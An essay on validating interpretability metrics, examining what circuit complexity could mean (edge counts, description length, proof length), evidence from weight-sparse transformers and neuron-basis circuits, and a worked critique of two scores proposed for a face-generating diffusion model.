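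A held-out measure has to cover the same construct as the target, but the same trick should not raise both. Precision wouldn't have worked as a check on the index if ten cats had been enough to make precision high. The measure also has to stay held out. If developers choose designs by their absorption on first letters, they will need other concepts to check whether absorption has really fallen. Developers who train sparse models to obtain small circuits likewise need another measure of simplicity, since a lower edge count doesn't show that the mechanism is simpler.

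### Useful scores and valid scores

A valid measure can be useless for a given task. For example, a latent might be active on exactly the French texts, so that its description is perfect and its auto-interpretability score is deservedly high. If later layers get that information from somewhere else, amplifying the latent won't make the model write French. That failure would show only that the score doesn't measure the latent's influence on the output, which it isn't defined to measure.

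A score can also be useful without measuring interpretability. The change in confidence that Wang and colleagues used is good at finding latents that can steer the model, but it doesn't show what those latents represent. Its success is also less impressive because computing the score and steering the model both involve amplifying the latent.

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that comparing autoencoders with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train language models to follow instructions. A prompt is still the better choice for an engineer who only wants text about baseball, but it can't show which parts of the model respond to baseball. An autoencoder that does worse than prompting can therefore still be useful for studying the model.

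A score's failure to predict an outcome counts against its validity only if the construct implies that outcome. If "interpretable" means that people can tell when a latent will be active, the score need not predict steering. If it means that the latent stands for a concept the model uses, steering with highly interpretable latents should usually work, and the weak correlation with steering counts against the score. Even then, the experiment may be at fault. AxBench applied one steering strength to all latents, and Jørgensen and Hansen, who tuned the strength for each, got much better results. Researchers should decide which meaning they intend, and what would be a fair test of it, before they see the steering results.

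## What circuit complexity could mean and how each meaning can be tested

Researchers can try to measure how complicated a mechanism is by counting the parts of its circuit. The count depends on what they treat as a part, how they search for the circuit, and how closely the circuit has to imitate the network. "Circuit complexity" also has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with this one.

In computer science, the circuit complexity of a function is the number of gates in the smallest logic circuit that computes it. XOR takes four gates if only AND, OR and NOT are available, as in "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and one if XOR gates are available. Switching to a different set of gates multiplies a circuit's size by at most a fixed factor, because a few new gates can replace each old one. Circuit complexity is a property of the function, so XOR's complexity stays the same even if a network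 uses a thousand neurons to compute it.

Interpretability researchers usually use "circuit complexity" to mean the complexity of a circuit they have found in a trained network, which depends on both the network and how they study it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) instead examines how much computation it takes to find such circuits.

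### Four candidate measures

The simplest candidate is the number of nodes or edges in the smallest circuit that is faithful enough. If |C| is that number and ε is the largest acceptable departure from perfect faithfulness,

$$\text{size}_\varepsilon = \min_C \{\, |C| : |1 - \text{faithfulness}(C)| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

With an ε of 0.1, the circuit's faithfulness must be between 0.9 and 1.1. A lower limit alone would also admit circuits that overshoot, such as the one with a faithfulness of 3.48.

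Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons, so their benchmark uses a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Each edge counts in proportion to the share of its source component's neurons that are in the circuit. Suppose a component has 768 neurons and ten outgoing edges. Including all 768 neurons adds 10 to the count, and including 192 adds 2.5. The benchmark then divides the total by the number of possible edges.

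This puts both kinds of circuit on one scale, but it assumes that every neuron carries an equal share of an edge's information. If a single neuron carries all the relevant information in ten edges, a circuit with only that neuron counts as 0.013 edges. The rule also counts a whole component as many edges, which Mueller and colleagues think is why methods that select components did badly. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, attribution patching with averaged gradients had a behavioural gap of 0.27 when it selected components and 0.03 when it selected edges.

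Description length, the third candidate, is the number of bits needed to specify a circuit. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) uses a version of it to train networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Its complexity penalty is (log n)/n times the number of active nodes and edges, where n is the number of data points. For a given dataset, this penalty ranks networks exactly as counting their active nodes and edges would. A nearly straight curve adds as much to the penalty as a very wiggly one, though the paper's formula would allow different amounts.

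A fuller description length could give a different result from the edge count. Naming one edge takes about 10 bits if there are 1,000 to choose from and 20 bits if there are a million, so a nine-edge circuit takes about 90 bits in the small network and 180 in the large one. An efficient code can also encode a structure repeated ten times by describing it once and giving the number of copies, whereas the edge count rises tenfold.

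The last candidate is the length of a proof that the network reaches some level of accuracy. The idea is that someone who understands a simple mechanism can prove that it works without checking every input.

| Measure | What its value depends on, besides the function |
|---|---|
| Circuit complexity in computer science | The permitted gates |
| Smallest faithful circuit | The network, the prompts, the ablation, the required faithfulness and the units |
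| Weighted edge count | The same, plus the rule for converting neurons into edges |
| Description length | The network, the units and the code |
| Length of the shortest proof | The network, the set of inputs, the accuracy to prove and the rules of proof |

Published values also depend on the search, because researchers report the smallest circuit or shortest proof they found, and a smaller or shorter one may exist.

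### One function with two edge counts

Suppose a network receives four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and has to output *a*. In one such network, each of four hidden units copies one input, and the output copies the unit that holds *a*. The circuit has two edges, one from *a* to that hidden unit and one from the hidden unit to the output.

In another network, the hidden units mix the inputs:

$$g_1 = \tfrac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad g_2 = \tfrac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad g_3 = \tfrac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad g_4 = \tfrac{a-b-c+d}{2}$$

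The output is half the sum of these units, which equals a because the terms in b, c and d cancel. If edges outside the circuit carry zero, the smallest circuit that outputs exactly a has eight edges, four from a to the hidden units and four from those units to the output.

The two networks compute the same function, and rotating the hidden layer would turn one into the other. With 4,096 hidden units, such a rotation could turn two edges into 8,192. So, unlike with logic gates, no small fixed factor limits the effect of changing units on the edge count.

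The edge count also depends on the rules of the test. If researchers may rescale the circuit's output, two edges are also enough in the second network, because the route through g₁ alone gives a/4, and multiplying by four gives a. But the network uses four routes, so the smaller circuit is a worse description of it.

### Why a search gives only an upper bound

A large network has too many possible circuits to check them all. The size of a faithful circuit found by search is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit, which may be much smaller.

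*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of a network that has two inputs and XORs the outputs of six components. Component 1 outputs the second input. Components 2 and 3 output the first input, components 4 and 5 output the XOR of the two inputs, and component 6 always outputs zero. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs the second input.

A search that removes one component at a time can remove component 6, but then it has to stop, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. Yet component 1 is enough by itself. "Minimal" can therefore mean several things:

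| What "minimal" requires | Circuit that qualifies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Removing any one component breaks it | Components 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Removing any one component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Removing any set of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 | 2 |
| No smaller circuit works | Component 1 | 1 |

Hadad and colleagues also show how to bound the minimum from below. Suppose that removing components A and B together leaves no faithful circuit, and that removing C and D together doesn't either. Every faithful circuit must then contain A or B, and also C or D, so it has at least two components. The argument assumes that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The assumption fails in the XOR example, where component 1 is faithful alone but not together with component 2. Hadad and colleagues give conditions that guarantee the assumption holds.

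In some runs on small image classifiers, the one-at-a-time search reached the lower bound on circuit size, so those circuits were as small as possible. Computing this bound requires formal verification, which doesn't yet scale to leading models. For language models, researchers generally have only upper bounds on the size of the smallest circuit.

Circuits also get larger when the test of faithfulness is stricter. In a classifier of handwritten digits, circuits had 12.6 neurons on average when they had to match the network on sampled inputs, and 15.8 when they had to match it on every input in a small neighbourhood of those samples. Only 19% of the circuits that matched on sampled inputs passed the stricter test.

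### Smaller circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) chose circuit size as their main measure of interpretability. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each node is very small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they trained a mask to select which nodes to keep and froze the others at their average activation. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer, and took the geometric mean of the edge counts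 over the 20 tasks.

At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this reduction follows from defining circuit size as the number of edges. If 20 nodes in a circuit feed into 20 others, the circuit has 400 edges in a dense model but far fewer in a model where most weights are zero, even with the same number of nodes.

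*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on simple stories, counted nodes, whose number doesn't automatically fall when weights are set to zero. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The reduction therefore seems real, though it may be smaller than the edge counts suggest.

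Gao and colleagues have some good evidence that their small circuits are understandable. They spent about a day on each of three circuits and could explain what the parts did. One circuit decides whether to close one or two brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did, even in the full model. Ablating only the circuits' nodes also severely harmed performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

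This evidence supports weight sparsity more than circuit size as a measure. Gao and colleagues picked the three circuits because they seemed simple and did not compare them with larger ones, so they could not show that people find circuits with more edges harder to explain. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

Another sign of simplicity is how well a circuit works when each node can take only two values, because a node that is simply on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits, but restricting their nodes to two values generally hurt performance more. The results were noisy, but they suggest that some of the complexity may have moved from the connections into the activations.

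### When the smallest circuit is the wrong one

The replication also found that a small circuit can do a task in a different way from the network. Gao and colleagues required a low loss on the task, which a circuit can achieve without agreeing with the full model. The replication changed a pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task.

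Normalization partly explains this. Pruning shrinks the activations, and the model's final normalization step then scales them back up, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. The same rescaling reduced eight edges to two in the example with four inputs. When the replication fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

Circuit size also depended on the type of ablation. Replacing activations with zeros usually produced much smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, which gave a circuit of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The same model and task can therefore yield circuits of 10 or 100 nodes.

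In another task, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names always had opposite genders in the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of such prompts right. The replication's conclusion that researchers shouldn't simply try to make circuits smaller at a given loss seems right, because a circuit can't be used to measure a mechanism's complexity unless it contains the mechanism.

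### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Work on sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse models usually starts from the belief that circuits made of ordinary neurons are too large to be useful. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and showed that this belief resulted partly from the units and search methods researchers had used.

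Earlier comparisons used the outputs of an MLP layer. The new study used the activations of the neurons inside the layer, which the model multiplies by a fixed matrix to get those outputs. The two sets of numbers describe the same computation, but circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller. This is the same effect as in the rotated hidden layer, but in a real model with eight billion parameters.

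Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder latents. That gap closed when the researchers changed how they estimated each neuron's importance, while keeping the model and units the same. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Gao and colleagues similarly found that training masks gave much smaller circuits than selecting nodes by estimated importance, though they still found some unnecessary nodes and removed them by hand.

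Subject-verb agreement looks much simpler when measured in neurons (200) than in edges. When the study ablated individual edges among the 1,000 most important neurons, it took about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. Whether the mechanism counts as "sparse" depends on which of these numbers one reports.

A circuit's measured size also depends on how researchers group its parts. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the study found a circuit of 257 neurons. The researchers then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, amplifying or suppressing the group changed the model's top answer. The circuit's size could reasonably be 257, 23 or 6. The six-group description is closest to how a person would explain the mechanism, but it leaves out the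 most.

### The length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a transformer. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its guarantee.

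| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The way attention combines the numbers means that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the original one. The second proof uses this fact, which makes it about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

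Proof length has an advantage over circuit size because a proof must hold in the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained. A circuit, by contrast, may score well because the ablated parts happened to take helpful values.

A proof's length also means little without the accuracy it guarantees. Some proofs of about 2²¹ operations guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Better mathematics can double the guaranteed accuracy for the same network at about the same proof length, as the last two rows of the table show. A published proof length is therefore an upper bound on the length needed for that guarantee, and it depends on the researchers' skill.

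Most of this literature treats proof length as a measure of understanding. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes using it to judge the quality of an understanding, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. If a proof gets shorter when someone understands the network better, its length depends on that understanding as well as on the network. Only the length of the shortest possible proof could be a property of the network alone, and nobody knows that length.

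Gross and colleagues support the link between proof length and understanding by showing that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer "unexplained dimensions", the free parameters that remain once one accepts the proof's assumptions. This evidence is weakened because the two quantities are not independent. A proof that tries every input leaves 64⁵, or 2³⁰, unexplained dimensions, one for each pairing of an input with a possible answer, and the same number is a factor in the amount of computation the proof requires. Their evidence that good explanations give better guarantees is more independent. For several types of proof, the guarantee was higher in networks that the approximation fitted better.

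A long proof may also reflect a shortage of proof techniques. Small errors in different parts of a network usually cancel, but anyone writing a proof has to assume they add up unless they can show otherwise. Gross and colleagues found that this assumption could make a guarantee worthless even when the actual error was tiny. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, so a simple mechanism in a noisy network might have only long proofs.

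### What happened to complexity measures in software

Software engineers have tried to measure the complexity of programs since the 1970s. The best-known measure is the cyclomatic number, which for a simple program is the number of decision points plus one, so a program with three "if" statements scores 4. *Evaluating software complexity measures* (Weyuker, 1988) listed nine properties that a complexity measure should have and found that none of four measures, including the cyclomatic number and a count of statements, had all nine.

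Some of the properties carry over to circuits:

| Weyuker's requirement for programs | Does an edge count meet the equivalent for circuits? |
|---|---|
| Two programs that compute the same function can differ in complexity | Yes |
| Renaming variables changes nothing | Yes for reordering neurons, no for rotating a layer |
| A program is at least as complex as each of its parts | Yes |
| Rearranging the statements can change the complexity | No, since nine edges count as nine in any arrangement |

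The first requirement rules out circuit complexity in the computer scientist's sense, which is the same for all networks that compute the same function. The second requirement raises the question of whether rotating a layer is just a renaming. It arguably is for a layer without a function like ReLU, and an edge count then fails the requirement. The case for counting neurons is better when they pass through such a function, because a rotation then changes what the network computes. This may be why the neurons inside Llama's MLP layers gave much smaller circuits than the layers' outputs.

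*A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties* (2014) applied Weyuker's nine properties to a measure that counts the data dependencies in a program, much like counting edges. It recommends such checks alongside experiments to ensure that a measure's results and their interpretation are theoretically sound.

The cyclomatic number has empirical problems as well as theoretical ones. Martin Shepperd argued in 1988 that for much software it was little more than a proxy for the number of lines. Longer programs have more decisions, more bugs and higher maintenance costs, so a measure of length will predict all of these. Later work found that the cyclomatic number tracks length less closely in single functions than in whole files, so the two aren't identical. But anyone who claims that the cyclomatic number measures complexity has to show that it predicts something that length doesn't.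 Briand, Morasca and Basili (1996), in *Property-Based Software Engineering Measurement*, wrote that only size was reasonably well understood, and that accepting a new measure was "mostly a matter of belief".

The equivalent test for circuits would compare a proposed complexity score with plain size. Suppose researchers time how long people take to explain each of a set of circuits. In this invented example, the score correlates at 0.60 with the time taken, edge count correlates at 0.65 with the time, and the score and edge count correlate at 0.85 with each other. The correlation between score and time with edge count held constant is

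$$\frac{0.60 - 0.85 \times 0.65}{\sqrt{(1-0.85^2)(1-0.65^2)}} \approx 0.12$$

Nearly all of the 0.60 came from size, so it was weaker evidence than it appeared. Scores that estimate complexity from activations, without finding a circuit, need this test just as much.

Edge count needs its own discriminant test to check that it doesn't just reflect the size of the network, the length of the prompts or the difficulty of the search. Gao and colleagues did a small part of this test when they enlarged their models but kept the number of nonzero weights constant. The circuits got smaller, so circuit size did not just reflect the total number of parameters. Proof length does less well on this kind of test if the proof tries every input. Such a proof becomes about 80 times longer when the task is to find the largest of five numbers instead of four, although the network can use the same mechanism.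 The proof that checks only simpler sequences becomes about 1.6 times longer.

### Predictions a valid measure should satisfy

Researchers have tested some of the predictions that follow from calling a count "complexity", though rarely on purpose:

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Tasks that need more steps have larger circuits | Mixed, with no controlled test |
| A task the model never learned needs a larger circuit than a similar one it did learn | Held for the pronoun task, 30 nodes against 10 |
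| Equivalent descriptions of one computation give similar sizes | Failed by a factor of 100 in Llama |
| A better search leaves the size about the same | Failed in Llama and in weight-sparse models |
| Two tasks together need at least as large a circuit as either alone | No direct test |
| People explain smaller circuits faster, at equal faithfulness | No direct test |

The prediction about two tasks is an easy way to check the search. Any circuit that does both tasks well enough also does each one well enough, so the smallest circuit for both can't be smaller than the smallest circuit for either. If a search returns 40 edges for one task and 30 for the pair, it has missed a smaller circuit for the single task.

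Evidence on graded difficulty comes from comparisons that researchers made for other reasons. Gao and colleagues describe counting brackets as more complex than closing strings, yet their bracket circuit is smaller, with 7 nodes and 4 edges compared with 12 nodes and 9 edges for the string circuit. The comparison is unfair because the circuits come from different models and the researchers simplified the bracket circuit further by hand. As expected, the bracket circuit has more edges between its main parts and the rest of the network (283, compared with 41 for the string circuit). The number of these edges measures how entangled a circuit is with the network around it, which may be closer than its size to what makes it hard to understand.

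The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes two sets of school science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 93% of the easy set and 79% of the challenging set correctly. If harder questions need larger circuits, circuits of a given size should imitate the model less well on them. The behavioural gap was larger on the harder questions for four of the seven methods tested on both sets, equal for two and smaller for one. This is weak support at best, since a question can be hard because it requires an obscure fact rather than more steps.

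A better test would use one network and a family of tasks that differ only in the number of steps, such as following two, three or four links in a chain of names. The prompts should all have the same length, and the network should be equally accurate on every version. Repeated searches often find different edges, so researchers would need to run several searches for each version. They could make the test stricter by planting circuits of different sizes and checking whether the sizes they recover rise with the sizes they planted.

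## A worked validation of two published scores

Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, proposes one score for circuit complexity and another for attention specialization, and applies both to a network that generates faces. The preprint suits a step-by-step validation because it includes both formulas, a table comparing the complexity score with six other measures, and results from repeated training that weaken its own main claim. Many papers include none of these. However, one preprint can't show how common its problems are.

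A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Roy's model does this over 1,000 timesteps, numbered downwards, so t = 900 is near the start and t = 100 near the end. The model is a U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. Its attention heads work only at the two coarsest stages, on grids of 16 × 16 or 8 × 8 positions. Roy compared 2,000 artificial faces with 2,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

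For the activations F of layer l and the attention weights A of head h, the scores are

$$C_l = \sigma(F_l)\times\text{range}(F_l)\times\text{sparsity}(F_l), \qquad S_h = \frac{H_{\text{max}} - H(A_h)}{H_{\text{max}}}$$

Complexity, C, is the product of the activations' standard deviation, range and sparsity. Specialization, S, is one minus the ratio of the head's attention entropy to the entropy of uniform attention. The words "recalculated here" mark figures derived from Roy's published numbers.

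### A complexity score without a circuit

The complexity formula uses only one layer's activations, and no term in it refers to a circuit. Computing it requires no task, set of connections or test of faithfulness, so it could equally be computed from a list of daily rainfall totals. It also doesn't involve gates, edges, description length or proofs, the usual ingredients of circuit complexity.

Roy justifies the formula on the grounds that the standard deviation reflects how varied a layer's activations are, the range how much of the available space they use, and sparsity how selective they are. Because the formula multiplies the three, a layer needs all of them for a high score. But a layer in which every neuron is active on every image has zero sparsity, so its complexity is also zero, however many connections its mechanism uses.

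The range also makes the score depend on the amount of data. If activations are normally distributed, the expected range is about 5.0 standard deviations for 100 values and 7.7 for 10,000. The larger sample would raise the score by about 54% without any change in the network. Layers in a U-Net have different numbers of activations, so this could also distort comparisons between layers.

It is also unclear which published values the formula produced. Roy gives only one complexity formula and uses it for both "feature complexity" and "circuit complexity", but reports values of 0.015 to 0.040 for feature complexity and 0.109 to 0.120 for circuit complexity at the same timesteps. At t = 100, photographs score 82% higher than artificial faces on feature complexity (recalculated here) and 8% higher on circuit complexity.

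### What happens when activations get larger

Multiplying every activation in a layer by c multiplies both the standard deviation and the range by c, so complexity is multiplied by c² if sparsity stays the same. For example, a standard deviation of 0.5, a range of 4 and a sparsity of 0.06 give a complexity of 0.12. Doubling the activations raises it to 1 × 8 × 0.06, or 0.48.

Sparsity stays the same if it is the share of activations that are exactly zero. Roy doesn't define it, but the network uses SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that rarely outputs exactly zero, so the code probably counts activations below some threshold. Hurley and Rickard warn that such a count depends crucially on the threshold. Suppose the activations are 0.04, 0.08, 1 and 2, and the threshold is 0.1. Doubling them reduces the share below the threshold from a half to a quarter, so complexity still isn't constant, but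 it doubles instead of quadrupling.

A change in activation size does not always change what the network does. Many layers in a U-Net feed into group normalization, which subtracts the mean from each group of channels and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a layer's output goes only into a group normalization, and an engineer multiplies all of the layer's weights and biases by ten. The normalization cancels the factor of ten (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The network generates the same images, but the layer's complexity is 100 times as high.

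This works only if everything that enters the normalization is multiplied by the same factor, including any timestep signal, and no other part of the network uses the unnormalized activations. The second condition often fails for a single layer, because the blocks of a U-Net add their results to a main path. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, found that activations in a widely used U-Net kept growing throughout training. The blocks contained group normalization, but nothing normalized the main path.

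Multiplying one block's contribution to the main path by ten would give that block more influence and change the images. If every contribution is multiplied by ten, their proportions stay the same. If each block and the output stage also normalize what they read from the path, the images don't change, while complexity along the whole path rises a hundredfold. Roy's output stage begins with group normalization, and the convolutional blocks contain it, but Roy doesn't specify whether the attention blocks normalize their input.

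A complexity score should not change when all activations are multiplied by the same factor, unless someone can explain why larger activations would make a circuit more complex. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a measure of similarity between layers should also ignore such a factor, although they show that the relative sizes of different directions within a layer are similar across training runs and note that scale affects what gradient descent learns.

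### Agreement with six other measures

Roy correlated complexity with six established measures, using 88 values from different layers and timesteps. The ranges cover several training runs:

| Measure | Correlation with complexity | Effect of multiplying activations by c |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 0.991 to 0.992 | Multiplied by about c² |
| Gradient norm | 0.934 to 0.948 | Multiplied by about c |
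| Activation entropy | 0.27 to 0.30 | Depends on how it is computed |
| Effective rank | −0.24 to −0.20 | None |
| Intrinsic dimensionality | −0.22 to −0.15 | None, for common estimators |
| CKA self-similarity | −0.20 to −0.09 | None |

The first two correlations, which Roy regards as robust validation, use measures that don't capture circuit complexity and aren't independent of each other. Fisher information describes how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in its weights. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that adding it up over the weights gives the average squared norm of a gradient, so the first two rows are close to being one measure and its square.

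Fisher information and complexity also both tend to grow with activation size. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (Grosse and Martens, 2016) gives the gradient for a weight as the product of its input activation and the derivative at its output, summed over positions in the image. If those derivatives stay the same, doubling the activations doubles the gradient and quadruples the Fisher information. Doubling the activations also quadruples complexity.

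The measures with weak correlations do not depend on the overall scale of the activations. Effective rank estimates how many directions a layer's activations vary in. According to *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* (2026), its formula uses each direction's share of the total variance, so multiplying every activation by the same factor does not change the result. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, is normalized so that rescaling does not change it either.

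Activation size could therefore explain the whole pattern. Suppose layers differ only in activation size, and the logarithm of that size is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Complexity and Fisher information are then both proportional to size squared, so they correlate perfectly. The gradient norm is proportional to size, and its correlation with complexity is 0.93 (calculated here). These values are close to the published 0.99 and 0.93 to 0.95. This doesn't prove that size is the explanation, because real layers also differ in sparsity and derivatives, and Roy doesn't specify which weights the Fisher information covers. Recomputing the correlations with activation size held constant would be an easy check.

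Even if size doesn't explain the correlation of 0.99, the score adds little to Fisher information, with which it shares 98% of its variance. It would be simpler to report Fisher information directly.

Roy doesn't report any predictions made before the correlations were known. The argument that complex layers have diverse activations and use more of the available space most naturally implies a positive correlation with effective rank. The correlation was negative, which Roy explains by suggesting that complex processing is focused and selective. That explanation is also reasonable, but if the theory can accommodate either sign, the observed sign doesn't support the theory.

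The 88 values are also not independent, because a layer uses the same weights at every timestep and neighbouring layers share a main path. The values could come from 22 layers at four timesteps, or from 11 layers at four timesteps on both datasets. With 88 independent values, a correlation of 0.30 has a p-value of about 0.005, in line with the preprint. If the timesteps were close to duplicates, the effective sample size would be about 22, and p would be about 0.18 (recalculated here). The correlation of 0.99 would still be highly significant, but significance does not show what caused it.

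### Five training runs

The abstract of Roy's first version, from June 2025, reports that real faces need circuits 1.084 ± 0.008 times as complex as artificial ones, with p below 0.001. In the revised version, 1.084 is the ratio at t = 100 only. At t = 600 and t = 900 the ratios are 0.966 and 0.979, so the artificial faces score higher.

Roy then repeated the training with five random seeds and got an average ratio of 1.01 ± 0.11, with individual ratios from 0.82 to 1.15. The standard deviation across seeds is about 14 times the margin in the first abstract. Roy gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.10 and concludes that the difference between the datasets isn't statistically robust. That conclusion is right, though the usual interval for five values is somewhat wider, 0.87 to 1.15 (recalculated here). Roy deserves credit for publishing this result, but the revised abstract still describes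 real faces as requiring "measurably higher" complexity.

Small differences in activation size could produce all of this variation. Complexity depends on the square of activation size, so activations 9% smaller for photographs would give a ratio of 0.82, and activations 7% larger would give 1.15 (recalculated here, assuming equal sparsity).

Roy also reports a large effect size for the difference in complexity (Cohen's d = 0.80). Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The published means are 0.114 and 0.116, with standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.008, which give a d of 0.27 (recalculated here). Rounding in the published figures could raise this to about 0.43 at most. A calculation based on paired differences might give a higher value, but Roy doesn't describe one.

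The five runs can't separate real differences in complexity between the networks from noise in the score, because that would require analyzing each network more than once. The correlations with Fisher information and gradient norm hardly varied between runs, which Roy counts as evidence of robustness. They would be just as stable if they arose because all three measures depend on activation size.

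### Recomputing the specialization scores

The specialization formula can be checked against the three heads for which Roy tabulates both values. Dividing a head's entropy by one minus its specialization gives the maximum entropy that the published score implies. The last three columns are recalculated here:

| Head's label | Entropy | Published specialization | Implied maximum | Specialization with 64 positions | Specialization with 256 positions |
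|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detection | 3.18 | 0.238 | 4.17 | 0.470 | 0.603 |
| Global structure | 5.37 | 0.157 | 6.37 | 0.105 | 0.329 |
| Texture analysis | 3.09 | 0.245 | 4.09 | 0.485 | 0.614 |

Roy's formula uses base-2 logarithms, so the maximum should be 6 bits for a head with 64 positions and 8 bits for one with 256. None of the implied maximums is close to either value. Averaging over images can't explain the mismatch, because a head's average specialization always equals one minus the ratio of its average entropy to the maximum.

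If the code used natural logarithms instead, the maximum for 64 positions would be 4.16. The edge and texture heads would then have specializations of 0.235 and 0.257, which are within the published margins of error. The global head would still not fit, because its entropy is too high for 64 positions, and with 256 positions its specialization would be 0.03, not 0.157. The abstract also gives the texture head's entropy as 4.16 instead of 3.09. In natural logarithms, 4.16 would mean even attention over 64 positions and therefore zero specialization.

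Roy reads the entropies as a scale of specialization, from a focused "semantic integration" head at 2.68 to the global head at 5.37. That reading requires heads to be comparable across grid sizes. In *Training-free Diffusion Model Adaptation for Variable-Sized Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2023) derive an approximation for attention entropy in diffusion models:

$$H \approx \ln N - \frac{s^2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S \approx \frac{s^2}{2\ln N}$$

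N is the number of positions and s² is the variance of the head's raw attention scores, before the softmax function turns them into weights. The first formula is the paper's, and the second follows from it. Two heads with a variance of 2 are equally sharp in this sense, but their specialization is 0.24 with 64 positions and 0.18 with 256. At equal variance, a head on the coarser 64-position grid always scores a third higher than one on the 256-position grid. Subtracting the entropy from ln N, without then dividing by ln N, gives 1 for both heads.

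The evidence of repeatability has a similar problem. Roy lists attention entropy among the "highly robust" results, with an average of 13.10 ± 0.07 over the five seeds. But the entropies in the main dataset comparison are about 4.11, and the entropy of a head with 256 positions cannot exceed 8 bits. The five runs must have used a different calculation, so their stability isn't evidence that the published specialization scores are repeatable. The entropies of the datasets also barely differ, at 4.110 and 4.113. Using the published standard deviations, d is 0.03 (recalculated here), but Roy reports 0.60.

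### How the heads got their labels

A label like "edge detection" describes a function, and Roy reports no experiment that tests these functions separately. Such an experiment might ablate a head and measure whether the error rises more at edges than in textures. Roy ablated groups of layers and measured the error over the whole image. Ablating the middle layers raised the error most, by 154%. This is good evidence that the middle layers are important, but not that any head has a particular function. Roy writes in one passage that ablating the edge-detection circuits does similar damage on both datasets, but elsewhere leaves ablations of single heads to future work.

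Entropy can't provide the labels either. The edge head's entropy is 3.18 ± 0.12 and the texture head's is 3.09 ± 0.18, so the two are practically indistinguishable. The attention maps are also coarse, with each position covering a square of 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 pixels in an image 64 pixels wide. It would be hard to tell from such a map whether a head was attending to a thin edge or the texture beside it.

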